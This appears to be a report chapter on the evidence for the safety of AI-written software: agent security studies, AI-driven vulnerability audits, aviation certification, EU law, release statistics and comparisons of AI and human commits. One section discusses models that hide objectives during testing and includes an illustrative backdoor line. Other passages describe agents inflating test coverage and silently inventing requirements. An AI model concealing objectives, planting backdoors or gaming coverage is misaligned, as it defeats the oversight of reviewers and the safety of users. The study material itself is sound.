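In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) asked Claude Code and Codex to build the same web app, with logins, file uploads, search and administrator controls, and left the security choices to the agents. Each agent built the app three times in each of two repositories, for 12 sessions in total. Ong and Vikati then ran 33 fixed attacks on the finished code. They attributed most of the difference in scores to the web framework, so a supplier's choice of framework may matter more than its choice of agent. Anyone can rerun fixed attacks and get the same result, but the attacks cannot reveal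 a flaw that the researchers didn't anticipate. An app built for a test also has no real users or years of later changes.

Hyrax (2026), a vendor's research blog, recounts that researchers at the security company Wiz found 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages exposed within three days of the launch of Moltbook, an AI-built social network. The site's database had no row-level security, the rules that limit each user to their own records. A clinic that leaves out those rules would break its claim about patient records in the same way. Auditors hired to review only "the source code" might never have opened the database settings. Wiz's discovery was also not a full audit, so it is no evidence that the rest of Moltbook was sound.

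DryRun Security, which sells code-review software, had three coding agents build applications and reported vulnerabilities in nearly every type of application. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* quotes DryRun's chief executive, James Wickett, who noticed missing security components and faulty login logic in particular. DryRun gains from the finding, and the models it used are no longer the newest. Missing protections are still worth asking auditors about, because a line-by-line review covers only the code that is present.

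### Audits carried out by AI

Calif began its PHP audit at the end of July 2026, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model and OpenAI funding, and found its first serious flaw within days. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that if a request hit PHP's memory limit at a particular moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid, which corrupted its memory. An attacker without a password could use this to run commands on the server. Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that on one common type of server, the attack worked before any of the website's own code had run. Because the flaw was in PHP itself, even a perfect audit of a supplier's PHP code would not have found it.

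OpenAI presented the discovery as proof that AI can catch such flaws before criminals do. Calif was more cautious. It used generally available models and no special tools, and it gave more credit to its knowledge of PHP's history, including a similar memory-limit attack from 2004. Calif also writes that "everyone and every lab" had already run extensive AI-assisted audits of PHP. If so, all of those audits missed the flaw, which makes a clean AI audit fairly weak evidence that code is secure. But an expert who knows what to ask can now find much more with AI's help.

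The price of a search has dropped dramatically:

- Searchlight Cyber had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra look for a way into WordPress, the website software. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* put the cost at about $25.
- Sansec spent about $10,000 on extensions for online shops, or $2 each, which implies some 5,000 extensions. People had checked 30% of the results and found no false alarms, though the type of flaw was sometimes wrong.
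- OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports $1.2 million in model costs for 948 validated flaws in the Linux kernel, each with a generated patch. That is about $1,270 per flaw.

These sums leave out the researchers' time, and people rarely publish the price of a search that found nothing. Sansec's pipeline also ignored attacks that combine several steps and checked only the latest version of each extension. A supplier can afford to repeat a $2 search for every release, which no human audit could match, but the search covers only simple attacks.

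More findings also take more work to sort. In its first week, the programme that later funded Calif's work found hundreds of bugs across 19 open-source projects and produced 64 pull requests. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) warns that maintainers must separate real flaws from plausible false ones. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the programme has security engineers review findings before maintainers see them. A supplier who buys a cheap AI audit needs to budget for this review too.

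In an AI audit, the search method can matter more than the model. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test by Eddie Zhang on an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a tool for managing network addresses. One autonomous agent missed the flaw after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens, and leading models found it only some of the time. A smaller model running on Zhang's own equipment found it every time, because a simple program made it go through the repository file by file. An AI audit report should therefore list the model, its instructions, the files it examined and the number of runs.

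AI auditors can also misjudge severity. In Vinyl Cache, a program that speeds up websites, one Claude agent missed a flaw, and another found it but dismissed it as a crash the server would recover from. PentesterLab (2026) adds that further investigation found a way to use the flaw to capture other users' passwords and requests.

If Claude wrote the booking service and the audit firm also relies on Claude, the firm's misses may be correlated with Claude's mistakes, even though the firm is independent of the supplier. The correlation ρ from the first section applies to audits as it does to tests. The two discoveries of the PHP flaws were also less separate than they look. Wiz found the flaws weeks after Calif, without knowing of Calif's work, and used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but it also used GPT-5.6 Sol.

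The clinic can ask for a different model family and for a person to read the record-access code unaided. It can also estimate d with the past-defect test suggested earlier for AI reviewers, using ten real flaws the supplier's agent once wrote. Finding nine of ten would be encouraging, but with so few flaws the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. Invented flaws would be a poorer test because they may not resemble the mistakes this model makes and overlooks.

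### Can a test show that something is absent?

Some claims are about what software does not contain, such as a backdoor. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a May 2026 position paper by Seth and Sankarapu, examines such claims about AI models. Laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and will not escape human control. Developers mostly respond with behavioural tests, which record the model's output on set tasks. But a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same record as a model without one, so passing more tests cannot distinguish the two.

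Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access independent evaluators need to verify a claim and the access they have. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents, and discuss seven in detail. Each of the seven contained at least one claim that outside evaluators could not check with their current access. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as evidence that a model has some ability, or that its bias stays within a limit. For hidden objectives they want evidence from inside the model, which outside evaluators rarely have the access to collect. In one study they cite, a simple classifier that read a model's internal activity caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones.

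Defenders of behavioural testing point to aircraft and medical devices, which regulators approve on the strength of tests and a written safety case. Seth and Sankarapu reply that physics and chemistry limit how those products can fail, and that nothing comparable limits an AI model. Their reply is persuasive for deliberate concealment but less so for ordinary failures, which tests often reveal. A failed test is good evidence of a problem, even if a pass proves little, and the blackmail attempts that their paper cites as a warning were found in behavioural tests.

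Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is that evidence from inside a model may be just as fragile, because a classifier can give repeatable results without tracking what matters. They would require three different kinds of internal evidence to agree, and they propose a voluntary trial to test whether that works. Their survey of the rules also relies partly on judgement, and they checked only four of its 21 entries against the original legal text.

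For code, the argument holds in full against anyone who can only test from outside. Suppose the upload library contains this line:

```
if name == "q7-export.pdf": return all_letters()
```

A penetration tester could send a million files and never use the file name that triggers a backdoor. An auditor with the source can read the backdoor's code, and a coverage report would flag it as code that no test has run. For some properties, a proof can rule out every such backdoor, within the limits of its specification and trusted base. Auditors have no equally direct way to read an objective in a model's billions of parameters. But a buyer who gets the source audited doesn't need to know whether the model that wrote it had hidden objectives, as long as the auditors would recognise any harmful code those objectives produced.

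An auditor with 3.6 seconds per line may read past a backdoor, especially one that looks like an ordinary mistake, such as a missing check. People read PHP's public source code for decades, yet the critical memory flaws survived until 2026. Access to the code lets auditors check a claim that something is absent, but they will check only part of a 60,000-line program. It seems best to keep such claims narrow. For example, auditors can credibly report that the 400 lines controlling access to records contain no hidden exception.

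That stops working if the release itself calls an AI model. If the booking service uses one to sort referral letters, auditors can read the code that calls it and limit which records it can reach, but they can't tell from that code how the model will sort a letter nobody has tested.

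## Meeting certification rules and legal duties

The clinic can decide how much evidence to demand from its supplier, but aviation regulators have long required aircraft makers to show how their code was developed as well as how it performed in tests. Car makers work to a similar standard, and since September 2026 some legal duties have also applied to ordinary software sold in the EU.

### From requirement to code to test

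The main standard for software in aircraft is DO-178C, which the industry bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published jointly (EUROCAE calls it ED-12C). In its guidance on airborne software, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts DO-178C as one way to meet the airworthiness rules. A developer may propose another way but must show it is just as safe.

The standard demands more evidence where a failure would do more harm. Suppose a cockpit display hides the airspeed when the latest sensor message is too old or damaged:

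```
if too_old or damaged:
    hide_speed()
```

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Coverage the tests must reach | Fewest tests for these lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic | Each condition has changed the outcome by itself | 3 |
| B | Hazardous | Each decision has gone both ways | 2 |
| C | Major | Each statement has run | 1 |
| D | Minor | None | 0 |

If the programmer had written `and` instead of `or`, the code could still pass at Level B with two tests, one using a message that is both old and damaged and one using a message that is neither. Level A also needs tests in which only one of the two conditions is true, and the code would fail those.

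DO-178C also requires every requirement to be traceable to code and tests, and every piece of code to be traceable to a requirement. Testers write the tests from the requirements and measure coverage afterwards, so a line that no test has run indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or code that shouldn't be there. A coding agent can easily defeat this check by reading the untested line and writing a test for it, which raises coverage to 100% without revealing that a requirement was missing.

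The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, has the same chain from requirement to test. Its levels also run from A to D, but D is the strictest, and the standard recommends the most demanding kind of coverage most strongly at that level.

### A timeout nobody asked for

Suppose the requirement for the display is "show the airspeed from the latest valid message". The requirement sets no age limit for a valid message, so the agent picks five seconds and doesn't mention it. If the messages stop while the aircraft is losing 3 knots a second, the pilot will see a speed up to 15 knots too high before the display hides it.

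DO-178C calls such an addition a derived requirement, meaning one that developers introduce and that doesn't follow directly from a requirement above it. The standard lets them introduce one, but not silently. For the timeout, the team would have to do the following:

1. **Find it.** A reviewer traces each line to a requirement and discovers that nothing asks for five seconds.
2. **Write it down with a reason.** The team decides that half a second is better, because the error then stays below about 1.5 knots, and records both the number and the reasoning.
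3. **Send it to the safety engineers.** They look at the whole aircraft and may object. If both pilots' displays use the same sensor, a brief interruption would blank both at once. They might settle on one second, with a warning to the crew, and accept an error of 3 knots.
4. **Test it.** Someone who works from the new requirement checks messages just under and just over one second old.

EASA's guidance also recommends identifying foreseeable errors, such as a timer that overruns, and specifying in the requirements how to handle them, which leaves less for the agent to invent.

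The first step is the weakest when an agent writes the code. A programmer who picks five seconds usually knows it was a choice and can declare it, but an agent may present the finished function as simply implementing the requirement. It would make sense to have a person, or a model from another company, list every number, default and fallback in the code that no requirement mentions.

### Qualify the tool or check its output

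A developer who uses a tool in place of a step that DO-178C requires must either have the tool's output verified as the standard demands or qualify the tool, which means showing that it is reliable enough for that job. A companion document, DO-330, sets out five qualification levels. A tool that writes code for Level A software needs the strictest, TQL-1, and one for Level D software needs TQL-4. A tool that only checks the code, and so could miss an error but not add one, needs TQL-4 or TQL-5. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, says the strictest qualification approaches the rigour of testing Level A software itself.

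A language model would have great trouble meeting that standard. Its developers would need requirements for what the model does and evidence linking its inner workings to those requirements, but training produces billions of parameters that nobody wrote to meet a requirement. leocamello, in *DO-178C Traceability*, instead stresses that a model can give different answers to the same prompt. A team can reduce that variation by fixing the model version and its settings, but a model that picks the same bad timeout every time is still wrong. AI providers also replace their models often, and a changed tool needs a fresh assessment.

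*Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) concluded that qualifying language models under DO-330 was "currently not feasible". It recommends that teams instead mark everything the AI produces and track whether someone has reviewed it. Seres works for Astra Labs, which sells AI software for this kind of record-keeping, but the advice follows from the standard. It also has a precedent in aviation, where many compilers are unqualified and teams verify the compiled program instead.

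Verification helps only if it can reveal a mistake. Seres gives the example of a generated test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test takes its expected value from a second call to the same function, so it can never fail. An engineer who checks the number of tests and their coverage would see nothing wrong.

ISO 26262 leads to a similar result. It classifies a tool by whether it could introduce or hide an error and, if so, how likely another step is to prevent or catch that error. Even a tool that could introduce or hide errors falls into the lowest class, TCL1, and needs no qualification if other steps will very probably catch them.

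*Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) applies these questions to an AI tool at NVIDIA. The tool reviews the written requirements for DriveOS, the company's operating system for cars, and flags any that seem wrong, incomplete or inconsistent, but it can't edit them. Di Miscio and Saracino expect it to qualify as TCL1, and they state that nobody may use it as the sole evidence that the requirements are adequate. They tune it to raise too many alarms rather than too few, because a missed defect is worse than an unnecessary review.

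Di Miscio and Saracino use AI because of the volume of work. They estimate that the documents for such a product form tens of millions of pairs, which would take people tens of thousands of working days to compare. But the tool's TCL1 classification depends on people and later steps catching what the tool misses. If engineers stop reading the requirements that the tool has passed, that assumption fails and the tool belongs in a stricter class. Di Miscio and Saracino list complacency as a risk, but their slides don't report how often the tool misses a defect.

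*An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025), written for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, goes much further. In this design, AI tools draft the architecture, write the code and tests, and carry out reviews, while conventional static analysis and coverage measurement check the results. People would need to step in only a few times. Slotosch, who co-founded a company that qualifies tools, calls the idea primarily theoretical and has not tried it. Static analysis and coverage measurement would both have passed the five-second timeout, so the few human interventions would need to cover the requirements and the expected test results.

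In *Culture Clashes*, a paper for the engineering society SAE, Thomas and Wagner (2026) warn against both relying too heavily on language models and rejecting them without good reason. They sort uses of the models by how independently the model acts, how much harm its errors could do, and how easily people can inspect its output. By those criteria, drafting a test that an engineer will read is much safer than changing code overnight. They conclude that the models offer substantial benefits but pose significant risks without safeguards.

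### Does the code follow the coding rules?

DO-178C requires a project to define a coding standard and follow it. One common choice is MISRA C++, which bans constructs that are ambiguous or easy to misuse. In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, Umer (2025) asked five free chatbots to write a program that calculates checksums, which are used to detect damaged data. Umer asked for code that was "100% compliant" with MISRA C++, then used a static analyser to count the violations.

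| Chatbot | Violations | Did it compile? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 | No |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 18 | Yes |
| Microsoft Copilot | 25 | Yes, with warnings |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32 | Yes |
| Meta AI | 67 | Yes, with warnings |

The three named models date from 2024 or early 2025, and Umer doesn't give versions for the other two. One prompt per chatbot is too few to rank them. The counts exaggerate the problem. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from a single line of sample data, and only one breach of a required rule was in the checksum calculation itself. ChatGPT corrected it when asked.

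A current agent can run the analyser and revise its code until no violations remain, so a clean result is easy to get. That result is useful evidence that the code avoids certain dangerous constructs, but not that the checksum is right.

### What regulators have said

In a September conference paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) writes that an AI tool may not need qualification if its output is "fully and independently verified". If people use unchecked output for work that affects safety, EASA wants the tool qualified, with stricter requirements for higher risks. The paper is about AI tools in general and doesn't mention code, but it applies the same principle as DO-178C.

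"Fully" and "independently" are strict requirements. A hasty approval doesn't satisfy "fully", and a second session of the same model hardly satisfies "independently".

Most current rule-making is about AI that runs in an aircraft, not AI that writes its software. EASA's first detailed AI rules, proposed in November 2025, cover systems that learn from data. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reported that generative AI would follow later. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical products, lists a more relevant draft standard, ISO 22440, on safety and AI. It has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

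The US Federal Aviation Administration also recognises DO-178C in its circular on airborne software, AC 20-115D, so a developer there faces the same choice between qualifying a tool and verifying its output. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration asks manufacturers for requirements, a risk assessment and test records in its 2023 guidance on device software. Neither document has a separate rule for AI-written code, so developers who use it need the same evidence as everyone else.

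### What the law asks of ordinary software

The supplier of the clinic's booking service has legal duties if it sells in the EU, even though the service needs no aviation certificate. The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most commercial software and connected devices. It covers the booking service because the supplier sells it as a product that runs on the clinic's own servers. If the supplier offered it only as a website, the act would generally not apply, though other EU cybersecurity rules might. If the supplier also offered patients a mobile app, the act would cover the app and the online services it needs to work.

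The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. Suppose the supplier learns at nine on Monday morning that attackers are using a flaw in the upload library. It must send an early warning to the national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency by nine on Tuesday, and a fuller notification by nine on Thursday. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The supplier must also tell affected users. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, with a final report due a month after the fuller notification. A known flaw that nobody has exploited doesn't trigger these duties.

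The other main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to:

- assess the product's security risks, taking into account its intended use, its surroundings and what needs protection, and keep that assessment up to date
- put the assessment into the product's technical documentation, and keep the documentation for at least ten years
- take care that outside components, including free open-source ones, don't make the product insecure
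- handle vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time than that.

Software already on the market by then is mostly exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies it later. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the exemption doesn't cover reporting. The duty to report continues even after support has ended, so a supplier needs to know what is in its old releases. According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the European Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance in July. The guidance isn't binding, but authorities are likely to follow it.

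The act describes its security requirements as technology-neutral, and manufacturers have the same duties for AI-written code as for other code, but AI can make those duties harder to meet. *SBOMs Under Pressure* (Trent, 2026), a blogger's commentary, argues that coding tools bring in code that never appears in a dependency list. For example, if an agent copies a function from a library instead of installing the package, the list won't name that library. When someone reports a flaw in the original function, the supplier has no record that its product contains a copy.

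The second EU law, the new Product Liability Directive, covers compensation and treats software as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must adopt it into national law. A person who suffers injury, damage to private property or loss of private data can claim without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A leaked medical record doesn't count as damage by itself, though data-protection law may entitle the patient to compensation.

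Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if it doesn't, they presume that the product was defective. The session transcripts and review notes described earlier could therefore help or hurt the supplier in court. A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. A supplier can't use this defence merely because nobody on its staff understood what the agent wrote.

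Guidance in the US and UK is less binding. The Secure Software Development Framework, from the US standards agency NIST, describes practices such as code review, testing and protection of the build system. Its current main version dates from 2022. US federal agencies had to collect signed statements from suppliers that they followed such practices until January 2026, when the White House budget office withdrew the rule and let each agency decide. The UK's Software Security Code of Practice (2025) has 14 voluntary principles, which include testing before release and knowing what components the software contains. A buyer can make either document binding by writing it into a contract.

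| Rule | Position in early December 2026 | What comes later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers must report exploited flaws and severe incidents | Risk assessment, documentation and the other product duties, from 11 December 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive | Doesn't yet cover new products | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| US framework | Voluntary unless a contract or agency requires it | No fixed date |
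| UK code | Voluntary unless a contract requires it | No fixed date |

### Are the existing rules enough?

The case for keeping the current rules is that they already require evidence about the product. An unexplained timeout violates DO-178C whether an agent or an engineer chose it. The EU's duties fall on the manufacturer, which can't pass them to a model. Separate rules for AI-generated code would also depend on developers labeling it honestly, and many AI-written commits have no label.

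In *AI Hallucination Cases*, on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) gave "no" as the quick answer to whether code from a language model can satisfy DO-178C, ISO 26262 or IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems. IEC 61508 has more than 50 documentation requirements for software, and a model might generate a false statement that it had met them all. As far as he knew, none of the standards made any provision for such code.

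His argument is strong against a developer who submits whatever the model produces, including the documents, but weaker against a team that writes the requirements, checks the code against them and produces the records itself. The absence of a special provision isn't a ban, and EASA's paper leaves that route open for AI tools.

But Ladkin's side is right that the standards assume the author understands the code. They rely on developers to notice their own additions and on reviewers to get real answers to their questions. With an agent, a team can produce every document the standard lists without anyone having done the thinking behind it. The existing rules seem to demand enough, but auditors should stop treating complete records as a sign that somebody understands the system. They could pick a few derived requirements and ask the team to justify the numbers in them, much as in a comprehension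 audit.

Suppliers of ordinary software could follow the rule on derived requirements with little extra work. If the agent that wrote the booking service set it to keep staff logged in for 12 hours, the supplier should list that number, with a reason, and show it to someone at the clinic. A receptionist would probably point out that four people share the front-desk computer.

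## Collecting evidence after release

Testers and auditors decide which inputs to try and which code to read. Once patients use the booking service, they supply inputs that no tester or auditor chose, from old phones and over bad connections. Their use reveals failures that every earlier check missed, but the patients suffer the consequences, so a careful supplier releases the service to a small group first.

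### Releasing in stages

Suppose the supplier sells the booking service to 40 clinics, each of which receives 200 uploaded letters a day. The supplier installs release 3.5.0 at two clinics, then at ten, then everywhere. During the rollout, the clinics still running 3.4.1 serve as a comparison. If failed uploads rise at all 40 clinics on the same afternoon, the cause is probably a phone network and not the new release.

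The first stage has to last long enough for faults to appear. If the new release loses one upload in 1,000, the chance of at least one loss in n uploads is 1 − 0.999^n. Two clinics that together make 400 uploads a day have a 33% chance of losing one on the first day, so a one-day stage would probably miss the fault. They need 2,995 uploads, or about seven and a half days, for a 95% chance.

The supplier can also send a copy of each real request to the new release while patients still get their answers from the old one. This is differential testing with real inputs, and it puts no patient at risk if the new release can't send emails or write to the live database during the test. The copies contain real patient data, so they need the same protection as the originals.

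### Monitoring and rollback

Most monitoring counts the errors that a program reports, so it misses the silent failures on Parris's list. To catch a lost letter, the supplier needs a check that doesn't rely on what the upload library reports. For example, a separate program could compare each night's upload confirmations with the readable letters on the disk.

To check the claim that no patient sees another's record, the monitor could compare the patient logged in to each session with the owner of every record sent in it. It shouldn't call the booking service's own access function, because it would then repeat that function's mistakes. The team should also create two invented patients and deliberately send one of them the other's record. If this doesn't set off an alarm, months without alarms are not evidence for the claim.

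Rollback means going back to the previous release, and a rehearsal is the only good evidence that it works. In a rehearsal, the team may discover that 3.5.0 changed the database so that 3.4.1 can't read new appointments. Rollback also can't make a record private again once a stranger has seen it. A staged release limits how many patients a privacy flaw can expose, but most of the evidence for privacy claims has to be collected before the release.

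When something goes wrong, the incident record should identify the release, the cause, the change that introduced the fault, and the checks that missed it. It should also include when the failure began and when someone noticed it. If the team usually takes a month to notice lost letters, a clean record for the latest month isn't yet evidence that no letters were lost.

### What failure-free use supports

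Suppose each upload fails with probability p, independently of the others, and past uploads are typical of future ones. The chance that n uploads all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n.

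If 500 out of 500 uploads succeed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/500), or about 0.6%. At a failure rate just under that bound, a clinic uploading 200 letters a day would still lose more than one a day on average.

To claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the supplier needs 29,956 uploads without a failure (ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) = 29,955.8, rounded up). One clinic would take 150 days to collect them, and all 40 together would take less than four. If one upload fails, the supplier needs about 47,400 uploads in total, with no second failure, to make the same claim. If the supplier fixes the fault, the count starts again because the fix creates a new release.

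At 95% confidence, the method can still mislead. If a supplier had 20 products that each failed slightly more than once in 10,000 uses, about one of them would complete 29,956 uses without a failure. A buyer who heard only about that product would wrongly conclude that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses.

### When the count misleads

Uploads often fail together. When the disk is full, every upload fails until someone clears it. For that kind of failure, the clinic's 150 days without a failure are closer to 150 trials than to 29,956, so the upper bound is 2% of days.

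Frequent updates keep the number of trials per release low. A clinic that installs a new release every week has only 1,400 uploads per release, which gives a bound of 0.21%. The team can count trials from earlier releases only if it can show that the update doesn't affect uploads.

**Changes in use** make old trials less relevant. Suppose all 29,956 letters were PDF files, and the clinic then invites patients to send photographs. If a tenth of uploads are now photographs and half of the photographs fail, the overall failure rate is 5%, which is 500 times the supposed limit.

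Attackers don't send typical inputs. No ordinary patient would trigger the backdoor in the audit example, but an attacker who knows the file name triggers it every time. A long record of normal use is therefore almost no evidence that the code is secure.

Even when the assumptions hold, some claims need more trials than anyone can run. Regulators want certain aircraft functions to fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing this by the 3/n rule would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the test would still take 34 years.

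Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed that a failure-free record by itself is weak evidence of future reliability. If every failure rate seems equally plausible at the start, software that has run for t hours without failing has a t / (t + s) chance of running for another s hours without failing. After 100 days without a failure, it therefore has only an even chance of lasting another 100. A stronger claim needs other evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that any available evidence could justify a claim of ultrahigh dependability.

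Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also concluded that testing can't feasibly show that software meets the very low failure rates life-critical systems require. They ruled out two alternatives. Engineers can't establish such rates by extrapolating from how quickly failures become rarer as they fix bugs. N-version programming doesn't solve the problem either, because showing that the versions fail independently at such low rates also takes too much testing.

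Computers can now easily simulate a billion uploads, but the result depends on how closely the simulation resembles real patients. The clinic's figure of 1 in 10,000 is modest enough to test with real patients.

### What should an operator publish?

A useful report gives failures together with the amount of use. For a summer at the 40 clinics, it could look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
| --- | --- |
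| Release and period | 3.4.1, with its hash, 1 June to 31 August |
| Amount of use | 735,200 uploads |
| How the operator checked success | Nightly comparison of confirmations with readable letters |
| Failures | Nine lost letters: eight when one clinic's disk filled up, one unexplained |
| Longest time to notice | 31 hours |
| Rollbacks | One, in 14 minutes, after two days of 3.5.0 at two clinics |
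| Changes in use | Clinics accepted photographs from 10 July |
| Not monitored | Letters that staff download and print |

The operator should leave out patients' details and any flaw it hasn't fixed yet. Legally required reports to the authorities are a separate duty with their own deadlines.

A supplier that reports nine lost letters may look worse than a competitor that reports none. A buyer should ask how the competitor would detect a lost letter, because it may have lost some without noticing.

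### Tracing known flaws back to AI

An operator learns about one product, but researchers have studied thousands of open-source projects to find out what happens to AI-written code after people merge it.

A security lab at the Georgia Institute of Technology runs Vibe Security Radar, which traces published vulnerabilities to AI tools. Many of these vulnerabilities are CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of known software flaws. For each one, the system:

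1. finds the commit that fixed the flaw
2. looks up which earlier commit last changed the faulty lines
3. checks that commit for an AI tool's label
4. has a language model work out the cause of the flaw and judge whether the labelled commit really introduced it.

By 20 March 2026 the lab had confirmed 74 cases among 43,849 advisories, according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* classed 14 of them as critical and 25 as high risk. One flaw on the tracker was in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that compared a sender's display name with a list of approved IDs. An attacker could get in by changing their display name to an approved ID.

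The 74 cases are 0.17% of the advisories, but AI's share of vulnerabilities may be higher. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, told The Register that the count is a lower bound and not a ratio, because AI may have written the code in other cases without leaving a trace. The lab's method also needs a published fix to start from. Four days later, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* showed 78 cases among 46,831 advisories, only 24% of which had a fix, so the method could have worked for at most about 11,200 of them.

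In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Zhao estimates that the true number of cases is five to ten times the confirmed count, or roughly 400 to 700. He reasons from projects like OpenClaw, which relies heavily on AI and has over 300 advisories. The lab could confirm only about 20 cases there because the project's developers had removed most of the labels marking AI-written code. Those cases still make up more than a quarter of the confirmed total, so the estimate depends heavily on one unusual project.

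The count rose from six in January to 15 in February and 35 in March. People were also using AI tools more, and the tracker doesn't measure how much AI-written code exists, so the rise may simply reflect more code.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) used static analysis to compare code before and after each of 302,579 AI-labelled commits in 6,299 repositories, and found that the commits had introduced 484,366 issues. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, which make code harder to maintain. Another 6.0% could make a program fail, and 4.7% concerned security. In one case, GitHub Copilot replaced a number in a test script with a named constant but never defined the constant. The script failed until a maintainer fixed it three weeks later.

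About 91% of the commits introduced no issues. Overall, the commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. Of the issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the reported issues by hand and found that 14% were false alarms.

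Liu and colleagues left out a human comparison because they had no reliable way to find code that people wrote without AI. Their study shows that AI commits introduce flaws that can stay in the code for months, but not whether human commits introduce fewer.

### Comparisons with human code

Khosravani and Mockus, whose census covered 180 million repositories, found that developers reverted (undid) 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human commits in the same projects, making Claude Code's revert rate 32% lower. The rate for Aider, another coding agent, was 82% below the human one, but the rate for OpenHands was 34% above it.

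Khosravani and Mockus also looked at which commit came just before a human bug fix in the same file. Claude Code had written that commit a third as often as expected from its share of all commits. They call this their weakest evidence, because many later commits were missing from their data and the commit they found was often not the true predecessor.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, July 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people, in the same Python repositories and periods. It divided each repository's period of agent use into quarters. In every quarter, a slightly smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's introduced bugs, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last quarter, when it was still tiny.

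Their bug-tracing tool is often wrong. In an earlier evaluation by other researchers, it found 67% of the commits that had introduced bugs, and only 39% of the commits it flagged had actually introduced one. Errors on this scale can make a twofold difference in bug rates look small. Suppose 10% of human pull requests and 5% of the agents' introduce a bug. A tool with this accuracy would flag about 17% of the human ones and, if it raised false alarms equally often for both, about 14% of the agents'.

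Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared AI-generated code with human code in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, published in March. They found the AI code by searching for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT", and matched it with human code of similar size, in the same language and from the same repository. A security scanner raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code. The rates for high-risk alerts were almost equal, at 0.514 for AI code and 0.52 for human code. AI code had more high-risk alerts in some languages, including C and JavaScript, and fewer in others, including Java and Python.

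The same study found little difference between AI and human code after a week, but over 30 and 90 days people changed the AI code more often and were slightly more likely to follow it with a fix. A small part of the code accounted for most of the difference. Mao and colleagues took the human code from stable periods before the project's first AI commit, which may have contributed to the difference because code from such periods would probably need fewer changes whoever wrote it.

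*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked added lines of code in 182 repositories for up to 13 months. People changed or removed agents' lines about as often as human ones, but they made corrective changes to agents' lines, mostly bug fixes, at a 46% higher rate. Agents' commits also introduced more security weaknesses. The maintenance burden of agents' code was about 6% higher for every additional 10 percentage points in the share of changes that a project merged without review. Projects that skip reviews may have other poor practices, so this doesn't prove that reviews would have reduced the burden.

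Results also differ between agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests. Within 90 days, developers reverted Codex's pull requests at about half the human rate and Devin's at about 1.3 times that rate. The other three agents' revert rates didn't differ measurably from the human rate.

### Why do the studies disagree?

| Study | How it found AI code | Human comparison | What it counted |
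| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Georgia Tech | Commit labels | None | Published vulnerabilities with a known fix |
| Liu and colleagues | Commit labels | None | Issues found by static analysis |
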